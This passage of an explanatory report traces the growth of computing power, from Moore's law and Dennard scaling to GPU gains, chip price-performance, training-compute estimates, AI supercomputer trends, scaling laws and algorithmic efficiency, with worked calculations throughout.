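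Larger dies, one of the three sources of growth in Moore's 1975 analysis, have also continued to raise the transistor count. Intel's 4004 of 1971 had about 190 transistors per square millimetre on a die of 12 square millimetres. A four-core Intel processor of 2014 had 7.9 million per square millimetre on a die of 177 square millimetres. The count grew about 620,000-fold, of which the larger area accounts for a factor of 15. Density grew 42,000-fold in 43 years, or one doubling every 2.8 years. Once dies reach the maximum size the printing equipment allows, the gain from enlarging them is nearly exhausted.

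### Signs of a slowdown

An average over half a century can hide a recent slowdown. Suppose that transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2010 and every three years from then until 2024. The average doubling time over the whole period would be only 2.2 years, but chips in 2024 would have about a fifth as many transistors as they would if the two-year pace had continued.

In 2023, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, put the doubling time at three years. TechRadar describes him as a long-standing supporter of Moore's law, so he had little reason to exaggerate its decline. But he was speaking about the industry in general, and such a remark is weaker evidence than a dataset. One of his predecessors, Brian Krzanich, had also acknowledged a slowdown. According to the encyclopedia article *Moore's law*, he compared it to the one Moore predicted in 1975 and called it a natural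 part of the law's history. The same article reports that processor designers date the slowdown to about 2010.

Better evidence may come from a new database of processors. Jonathan Koomey, known for his research on the energy use of computers, built it with colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, writes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" and that data through 2025 prove it. His graph shows the geometric mean of transistor counts on CPUs for each year since 1975. The geometric mean is an average suited to quantities that grow by multiplication. For chips with 1 billion and 100 billion transistors, it is 10 billion. The graph also has a regression line, which is the straight line that best fits all the years, and a second line that shows doubling every two years.

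Koomey's text does not state a doubling time. A regression line that rises more slowly than Moore's line would not by itself prove a slowdown, since a constant doubling time of 2.3 years would also produce such a line. To prove a slowdown, the yearly averages have to rise less steeply in recent years than before. Other researchers will need the underlying data to check this. The MIT Processor DB website originally announced a launch between late 2024 and early 2025, but in October 2026 Koomey planned the official release for a supercomputing conference that November.

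Koomey's finding and Our World in Data's two-year doubling can both be true. For the two chips in the example above, Our World in Data would record 100 billion transistors, ten times Koomey's average. If companies keep making a few enormous processors while most CPUs grow slowly, the maximum will rise faster than the average. Koomey's graph also leaves out AI chips such as Blackwell, which have some of the highest counts. His average can also change when companies sell a different mix of large and small processors, but it still describes the typical CPU better than a record holder does.

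The rising cost of factories is one reason to expect slower growth. Rock's law, usually credited to the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. By 2015 a new plant could cost about $14 billion. At that rate the cost grows 5.7-fold per decade, while transistor counts that double every two years grow 32-fold. If each factory still made the same number of chips per year, factory investment per transistor would fall to 18% of its starting level after ten years. It would fall to 56% if counts doubled every three years, and would not fall at all if they doubled every four.

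Rock's law is only a rough regularity, and some analysts argued that factory costs had levelled off in the late 1990s. The calculation also leaves out materials, wages and design. But it shows why slower growth in transistor counts matters financially. Companies can afford more expensive factories as long as each one produces enough additional transistors, and a longer doubling time reduces that gain.

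### Why more transistors once meant faster chips

For about three decades, smaller transistors made processors faster as well as cheaper. The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why in 1974, and their result became known as Dennard scaling. It starts from the power that a transistor uses when it switches:

power ∝ capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Capacitance is how much charge a transistor must move per volt, and frequency is how often it switches per second. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of the transistor to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage by the same proportion.

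1. Each transistor takes up half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance falls to 0.7, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast.
3. It uses half as much power, because 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.
4. Twice as many transistors at half the power each use the same total power.

The new chip therefore has twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat. These speed gains produced the rising clock frequencies behind Intel's 18-month figure. Our World in Data reports that computing capacity doubled every 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009. A hundredfold per decade describes the growth in computing capacity over that period well, although transistor counts grew more slowly.

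Dennard scaling required the voltage to fall with every new generation, and eventually it could not fall much further. A transistor switches on only above a certain threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold makes the transistor leak more current when it is supposed to be off. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains that the scaling rule had overlooked these two effects, which set a minimum power for each transistor, and dates its breakdown to around 2006. The formula shows what happens once the voltage stops falling:

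| Effect of shrinking transistors to 0.7 of their size | Voltage also falls | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times as fast | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 times | 1 time | 0.7 times |
| Power per area | 1 time | 2 times | 1.4 times |

At a fixed voltage, each generation of faster chips would give off twice as much heat from the same area, or 40% more if clock speeds stayed the same. Leakage would add to both figures. Heat limited practical clock frequencies to around 4 GHz, or four billion steps per second, and in 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* also dates the divergence between transistor counts and computing power to the mid-2000s. In supercomputers the slowdown appeared a little later. *Analysis of the carbon footprint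 of HPC* (2025) cites research that found the slowdown from 2008 onwards and research that attributed it to the end of Dennard scaling.

Manufacturers responded by using the additional transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the growth from one core to 16, 32 or more. But more cores help only when a program can divide its work among them. If 10% of the work has to happen in sequence, then 32 cores make the program at most 7.8 times as fast:

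1 / (0.10 + 0.90 / 32) ≈ 7.8

If a tenth of a program's work can't be split among cores, an unlimited number of cores could make the program only ten times as fast. This rule, known as Amdahl's law, is the main reason doubling the transistors no longer reliably doubles the speed of ordinary software.

Energy sets a further limit. Koomey found that the number of computations per unit of energy doubled about every 1.57 years, a rate of about 80-fold per decade. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* reports that one operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes some trillionths of a joule on modern AI chips. It puts the minimum for today's type of transistor at around a tenth of a trillionth of a joule. A chip that uses one trillionth of a joule per operation could therefore improve only about tenfold, which would take just over five years at the historical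 rate. The trend is already flattening, and according to the paper, further large gains will require new devices and materials.

### How AI chips kept improving

AI chips largely avoided the problem of dividing up the work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images by carrying out many similar calculations at once. Training and running an AI model mainly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and thousands of small cores can work on different parts of the same multiplication.

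At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that a single GPU had become a thousand times faster in a decade at inference (running a trained model), according to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*. The slides for his talk, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), start with the K20X, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and end with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. A thousandfold gain in ten years means performance doubled about every year. The magazine IEEE Spectrum named the trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive.

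Dally divided the gain into four factors that multiply to a thousand. The last two columns use the same method as the earlier analysis of Moore's 1975 figures.

| Source of the gain | Multiple | Doublings | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 | 4.0 | 40% |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | 37% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 1.3 | 13% |

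Nvidia's move from the 28-nanometre to the 5-nanometre generation of manufacturing technology multiplied performance by only 2.5, a rate of one doubling every 7.6 years. This figure may understate manufacturing's importance, because specialised circuits also need transistors, and better manufacturing makes room for them. Still, most of the decade's progress came from design changes, which cannot all continue.

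Number formats contributed the most. The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers, while the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, but AI models often tolerate that. The size of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so cutting the length fourfold makes the circuit about 16 times smaller, which matches Dally's factor. In practice, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that halving the length usually doubles a chip's speed. By that rule, the change from 32 bits to 8 would yield only a fourfold speedup, and the other improvements would account for more of the gain. Further savings are limited because a number can't be shorter than one bit, which allows only two values. Blackwell already supports 4-bit numbers, so at most two more halvings are possible.

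Specialised instructions improve performance by doing more arithmetic per instruction. A chip uses energy to fetch and interpret each instruction, whether it starts one multiplication or many. Nvidia's first Tensor Cores, introduced in 2017, multiplied two four-by-four matrices in a single step, which takes 64 multiplications. The slides show speed rising from 21 trillion to 125 trillion operations per second with the V100, the first chip with Tensor Cores. Larger instructions can reduce this overhead further, but the benefit shrinks as the overhead does. If a chip uses 10% of its energy on overhead, eliminating that overhead allows only 11% more arithmetic for the same energy.

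Sparsity means that many of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are zero. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This gives a one-time doubling of peak speed. A stricter pattern could save more, but developers would have to remove more of the model without making it worse. Many models do not use the feature. In slides for another conference, Dally listed the H100 at 2,000 trillion operations per second without sparsity and 4,000 trillion with it. For a model that cannot use the pattern, the thousandfold gain is closer to 500-fold.

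Only manufacturing can deliver the same kind of gain with each generation, and it was improving slowly. Dally was still confident that Huang's law would continue. He expected further savings from number formats and sparsity, and improvements in memory and communication circuits. These could extend the trend, but engineers would have to keep finding new ideas, because repeating old ones would give less each time.

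### Measuring GPUs on equal terms

Nvidia's later versions of Huang's law rely even more on these gains. In 2024 the company compared a 2016 chip's 16-bit speed of 19 trillion operations per second with Blackwell's 4-bit speed of 20,000 trillion with sparsity. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for about a factor of four, and sparsity for another factor of two. Without them the gain is about 130-fold, and the doubling time rises from 0.8 years to 1.1.

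Del Sozzo and colleagues attempted a fairer measurement. They collected data on 102 Nvidia GPUs for data centers, released between 2007 and 2025, and fitted an exponential trend to each quantity separately. These are their rates for the whole set, without sparsity, together with the growth per decade that they imply:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
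| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 62% | 1.4 years | 127 times |
| Peak speed with 32-bit numbers | 51% | 1.7 years | 63 times |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years | 31 times |
| Speed of data transfer from memory | 23% | 3.4 years | 8 times |
| Release price | 15% | 5.0 years | 4 times |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years | 1.6 times |

The peak 16-bit speed of a single GPU has grown slightly more than a hundredfold per decade. Part of this growth came from changes that Nvidia can make only once. For the fastest chip of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. The trend for these chips amounts to 13.6 doublings in 18 years, and the tenfold gain accounts for 3.3 of them. Spread over the same 18 years, the remaining 10.3 doublings took about 21 months each, close to the pace Moore reported for transistor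 counts. This rough calculation suggests that growing a hundredfold per decade required occasional large changes in design.

The gains also depend on the task. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs has fallen since 2022, as the company prioritized the shorter numbers used in AI. A chip can calculate only as fast as its memory delivers data. Since 16-bit speed has grown 62% a year and memory transfer speed only 23%, a chip must now do about 17 times as many operations on each piece of data as ten years earlier to reach its peak speed. Programs that cannot do this have gained much less than the peak figures suggest.

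### What a dollar buys

Faster chips do not make computing cheaper if their price rises just as quickly. What matters for cost is price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates it from sales. It adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides the sum by what buyers paid for them:

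performance per dollar = total speed of chips sold / total spending on them

Epoch AI's estimate covers 24 types of chip from the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2025, with prices adjusted for inflation. It gives more weight to chips that sell in large numbers than to rare ones. It also multiplies each chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with, so the score stays the same if a chip becomes twice as fast only because its numbers are half as long.

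By this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI still gave the same rate on its dashboard in November 2026. Ten years at that rate would give 54-fold growth, about half of a hundredfold increase. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year, or 22-fold to 159-fold growth per decade. A hundredfold increase requires 58.5% a year, so the data do not rule it out.

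Three years is also a short period for a trend that moves in jumps. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell, which offered much more speed per dollar than the H100. Measured from the first and last quarters alone, growth was about 40% a year, compared with 49% from the fitted line. Epoch AI also compares Nvidia's P100 of 2016 with its GB300, which reached the market in 2025. The GB300 is about 200 times as fast and costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much speed, which is again a doubling roughly every 1.7 years.

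Del Sozzo and colleagues found slower growth per dollar, 41% a year for 16-bit numbers and 31% for 32-bit numbers, but over a much longer period. Earlier studies by Epoch AI had put both at 30%. Part of the difference comes from the choice of chips, since Epoch AI's studies covered 170 devices from several manufacturers and separated Tensor Cores from ordinary cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues also cite work by Baily and others, which found that the price of a given computing speed fell by 24% a year, so a dollar bought 32% more each year. These rates imply growth of about 14-fold to 31-fold per decade, well below a hundredfold.

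Prices are the weakest part of all these estimates. Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its best chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of their per-dollar calculations. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, Epoch AI uses what the companies pay to have them made, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit margin. As a result, Google's TPU v6e chip looks like about two and a half times as good a value as the average purchase at the end of 2025. An outside buyer would probably have to pay more for it.

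### Faster programs on the same chip

Better software can increase performance without new hardware. Koomey points to *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020), whose best-known example is a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A simple version in Python, a language that is easy to write but slow to run, took about seven hours.

Rewriting the program in C, a language closer to the machine's own instructions, made it 47 times as fast. Dividing the work among the computer's 18 cores raised the total speedup to 366 times. Working on small blocks of the matrices, which kept the data in the processor's fastest memory, raised it to about 6,700 times. Using instructions that process several numbers at once raised it to more than 60,000 times, and the same computer now finished in less than half a second.

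A 60,000-fold speedup is almost 16 doublings, or about 24 years of progress at one doubling every 18 months. But the first program was extremely inefficient. The last one reached about 40% of the computer's theoretical peak, so further tuning could make it at most two and a half times as fast on that machine. AI developers rarely start from such slow programs, because Nvidia already supplies tuned software for matrix multiplication.

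A more typical gain for tuned software comes from Nvidia's Vera, a CPU for data centers. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports Nvidia's claim that adapting programs to the chip can make them up to 39% faster, which equals less than nine months of progress at the 18-month rate. Nvidia demonstrated this speedup for matrix multiplication, and it is unclear how much other programs would gain.

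## Records of AI computers and training runs

AI developers can increase their computing power without waiting for faster chips, and they have done so by buying more chips and running them for longer. The computing used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, enough for a hundredfold increase in less than three years. But companies rarely publish the figures, so this growth rate is based largely on outsiders' estimates.

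### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a fractional part. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate it.

One is to count the operations. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the numbers the model learns in training) takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. This gives a simple formula:

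training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

For example, Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The formula converts that to one pass through about 15.6 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The method is accurate if the developer discloses the sizes of the model and its training data, but many no longer do.

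The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* works through the case of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020. One version, iGPT-L, took about 2,500 days of computing on a single V100 chip, or one day on 2,500 of them. With a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%:

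2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

If the true utilisation was 50%, the answer rises to 1.35 × 10^22.

Sometimes a training run's computation can be estimated both from the hardware used and by counting operations. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) applied both methods to AlexNet, the image-recognition model whose success in 2012 set off the current wave of AI research. The hardware estimate was 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP and the count was 4.7 × 10^17. For a later project that searched automatically for good model designs, the hardware estimate was more than 40% higher than the count. OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three.

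Many estimates of the computation used in training are uncertain. Epoch AI sorts its own into three grades, with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 above and below the estimate. It gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as an example of the least certain grade, because the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

If a developer reveals almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI infers its training compute from its scores on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for one Chinese model, DeepSeek-v2, was 4.6 times too high. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that more compute leads to higher scores, because the method is based on that assumption. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computing while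 they answer.

Errors of this size affect estimates of growth rates less than estimates for individual models. If compute appears to grow fivefold a year over ten years, but the last estimate is three times too high, the true rate is 5 / 3^(1/10), or about 4.5 times a year.

### Why estimates of the growth rate differ

OpenAI found in 2018 that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every 18 months would have increased it about 11-fold over the same period. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, close to the rate of Moore's law.

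The 3.4-month doubling time came from only 15 systems, which OpenAI had chosen partly because they used a lot of compute for their time. It soon stopped fitting new systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who pointed out that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate it would have needed several hundred times as much.

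Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems and separated them into groups. Compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months after that for ordinary models. A second group of very large models, mostly from big companies, appeared in late 2015. These started with about a hundred times more compute, which then doubled every 9.9 months. A single trend line fitted to both groups is steep if it ends soon after the large models appear and flat if it starts there, which explains how OpenAI and Lyzhov could reach such different results.

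The separation of large models from the rest is not very secure. Sevilla and colleagues first chose the large models by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold, and said that other interpretations were possible. Their growth rate for the early period is based on 19 systems spread over 58 years. The plausible range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months, which includes both the 18-month and two-year versions of Moore's law.

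By 2024, Epoch AI had three times as many estimates. The compute used to train notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models that ranked among the ten largest at release, the single growth rate that fit best was 5.3 times a year, but growth had slowed to about 4.2 times a year around 2018. Including AlphaGo Zero and a related program lowers the recent rate to 3.3, because both were unusually large and came near the middle of the period, which makes earlier growth look faster and later growth look slower. Compute for language models had grown faster, by 9.5 times a year from 2017, largely because they started small. Its growth slowed to about five times a year once they caught up with the largest models of other kinds, around 2020.

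Epoch AI checked these rates by projecting from GPT-3, at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, to GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of four times a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP, and growth of five times gives 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is between them, at 2 × 10^25. This is a weak test because the data used to estimate the rates included GPT-4. With only the data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have had to choose between growth of three and seven times a year, and the projections for GPT-4 would have differed by a factor of ten.

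In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that the training compute of leading language models had grown five times a year since 2020 (90% interval, four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months.

### The largest known runs

Few of the recent data points behind this trend are public. Grok-3, released by Elon Musk's xAI in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. In a September 2026 overview, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the known record rose about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3-fold a year.

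If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 by the time of that overview. Several leading models had come out in 2026 by then, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. None had a known compute estimate above Grok 4's. They may well have used more compute, but their developers have not published enough for outsiders to tell, so there is little evidence that the trend continued into 2026.

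### AI supercomputers and the world's stock of chips

Large computers are harder to hide than training runs, because they need buildings, power and chips that other companies sell. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They fitted their trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when the systems began operating.

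The performance of leading AI computers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in each computer and the performance per chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which together gives the 2.5 (1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 2.5). Either one alone would increase performance about 110-fold in a decade. Power consumption grew by a factor of 2.0 a year and hardware cost by a factor of 1.9. By March 2025 the leading system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use.

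The growth rate also depends on which systems are compared. The leader in 2019 was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100 chips. The later Colossus was about 58 times as fast, so the record grew only 1.9 times a year. Summit was far ahead of most other AI computers of its time, so the top ten as a group grew faster than the record. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

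The record has since grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November 2026 the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

Adding up all the AI chips in the world avoids the problem of choosing systems. Epoch AI estimates from sales data that their total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. It had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when the institute published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The capacity sold per quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown by a factor of only about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales continue on that trend, growth in total capacity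 is likely to slow gradually towards the same rate.

### What these rates come to in a decade

| Quantity | Period measured | Growth per year | Doubling time | Ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months | 42 billion times |
| Training compute, ordinary models | 2010–2022 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months | 2.2 million times |
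| Training compute, very large models | 2015–2022 | 2.3 times | 9.9 months | 4,500 times |
| Training compute, leading language models | Since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months | 9.8 million times |
| World stock of AI chips, by capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months | 150,000 times |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months | 9,500 times |
| Power needs of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.0 times | 12 months | 1,000 times |
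| Hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 13 months | 610 times |

All these quantities have grown much faster than a hundredfold per decade. But the last column converts past rates into growth per decade, and most of the periods measured are shorter than ten years. The largest known amount of compute used to train a language model has risen 1,700-fold since 2020, and the rest of the ten-million-fold increase is extrapolation. Extrapolation also magnifies small uncertainties in the annual rate. Fourfold annual growth compounds to about 1 million-fold in a decade and sixfold growth to 60 million-fold, yet both rates lie within Epoch AI's interval.

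A growth rate also does not show how long its causes will last. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has been growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million would cost about $28 trillion ten years later.

### More chips, longer runs and more money

Epoch AI estimated how much of the growth came from hardware progress by fitting separate trends to the number of chips, the length of training runs and the speed of each chip. The estimates cover leading models since 2018. Each factor's share of the growth is calculated from logarithms, as in the earlier breakdowns by Moore and Dally.

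| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth | Ten years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 41% | 190 times |
| Longer training runs | 1.53 times | 33% | 70 times |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% | 31 times |

Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of 3.6 times a year, somewhat less than the 4.2 times that Epoch AI found for training compute itself. The gap arises because some models lack data on one or more factors. Utilisation may also have improved by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had usable figures.

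Chip speed grew 41% a year, the same rate as Moore's two-year doubling. That alone would have increased training compute about 31-fold per decade, but Moore's law explains only part of the gain in chip speed. If better manufacturing provided 13% of that gain, as in Dally's breakdown, it accounts for less than 4% of the growth in training compute, though his 13% figure may be too low.

Longer training runs are the source of compute growth that will most obviously reach a limit. If runs become 1.53 times as long each year, their length will grow from 100 days to more than a year in just over three years. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer and the other trends continued, training compute would grow about 2.7 times a year instead of 4.2.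 Developers could make up for this by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5.

One can also divide the growth into the money spent and the compute that each dollar buys:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. In Epoch AI's current figures, compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and spending by a factor of 3.5, so compute per dollar has grown about 43% a year. This is close to the 49% that Epoch AI found for the price-performance of chips. In logarithms, spending accounts for 78% of the growth in compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that costs rose more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). They spread the price of the hardware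 over its useful life and charged each run only for the part it used. With compute growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, their estimate puts spending's share of the growth at about 61%.

### What a hundredfold more compute buys

A model trained with a hundred times as much compute need not be a hundred times better at anything. The best-studied effect of more compute is on how well language models predict text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Researchers measure its error, called the loss, by averaging −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect prediction has p = 1 and a loss of zero.

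Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that the loss falls as a power of compute, provided that developers choose the best size of model and have enough data:

loss = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the experiments. A hundred times as much compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79, a fall of about 21%. Each further hundredfold increase lowers the remaining loss by the same fraction. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute, and the ten-millionfold growth in the table would lower it by only 55%.

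This formula cannot hold for ever, as Kaplan and colleagues recognised, because it lets the loss approach zero. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can always know the next word. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), used a formula with a minimum:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. The other two terms are the error from limited model size and the error from limited data.

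The new formula changed how developers use compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of it into larger models. Their results implied that a hundredfold increase in compute called for a model about 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about tenfold. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained with about the same compute.

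For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With a hundred times as much compute, split evenly between size and data, it gives 1.81. The total loss falls by about 6%, but the avoidable part, above the minimum of 1.69, falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12. The improvement therefore looks small when measured against the total loss and large when measured against the avoidable part. The minimum is also uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fit from Hoffmann's published charts and got a minimum of about 1.82.

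A small fall in the loss can still make a large practical difference, partly because the loss is a logarithm. If it falls by 21% from 2.5, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 8% to 14%. These gains multiply over a passage of 100 tokens, so the probability the model assigns to the correct passage rises about 10^22-fold.

The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on getting a sum right. If a model learns arithmetic and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.5, its average loss falls by only 0.045, even though it has gained a new ability.

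Many tasks require a long series of correct steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task in 8% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in 61%. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring, while the underlying accuracy improves smoothly. But someone who needs the whole task done still sees a sudden improvement.

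A model's loss does not show which abilities a hundredfold increase in compute will bring. Compute is also a poor guide to the importance of a single result. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, used roughly 20,000 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero in the same year. A larger model can also perform worse than a smaller one that is better made. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that greater scale accounted for about two thirds of the previous decade's improvement in language models, which leaves about a third for better methods.

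## Experiments and prices: the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability

Better methods can reduce the amount of computing that AI needs. If engineers can train an equally good model with half as many operations, the same computer can train two in the time it once took to train one. To measure this progress, researchers choose a fixed level of ability, such as a score on a test, and track how much computing or money it takes to reach it.

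Compute in FLOP and money in dollars are both measured on ratio scales. The test of ability can be much cruder, because it only has to show whether a model reached the chosen score, not how much better one score is than another. A hundredfold change is therefore easier to check in the compute or money needed to reach an ability than in the ability itself.

### Image classifiers since 2012

In *AI and Efficiency* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model, as their fixed level. They trained newer designs, mostly from public code, and counted the operations needed to train each one to that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which meant the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

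Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold, if one takes it to mean that a dollar buys twice as many operations every two years. The two gains multiply, since a better method needs fewer operations and a better chip makes each operation cheaper:

44 × 11 = 484

Matching AlexNet would have become almost 500 times cheaper in seven years. Better methods alone, halving the cost every 16 months, would cut it about 180-fold per decade.

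The compute needed fell faster in other tasks. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat a translation system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero at Go one year later with an eighth of the compute. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 surpassed its predecessor after three months with a fifth of the compute. These reductions imply halving times of about six months, four months and less than six weeks. The rate is higher over shorter intervals, probably because the first version of a system is wasteful and engineers remove the easiest waste first.

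Hernandez and Brown had data for only a few tasks and did not predict that the trend would continue. They also counted only the compute used in the final training run. Developers usually run many experiments first, and an automated search for a good design can reduce the compute needed for the final run while increasing the total.

### Why estimates for language models differ

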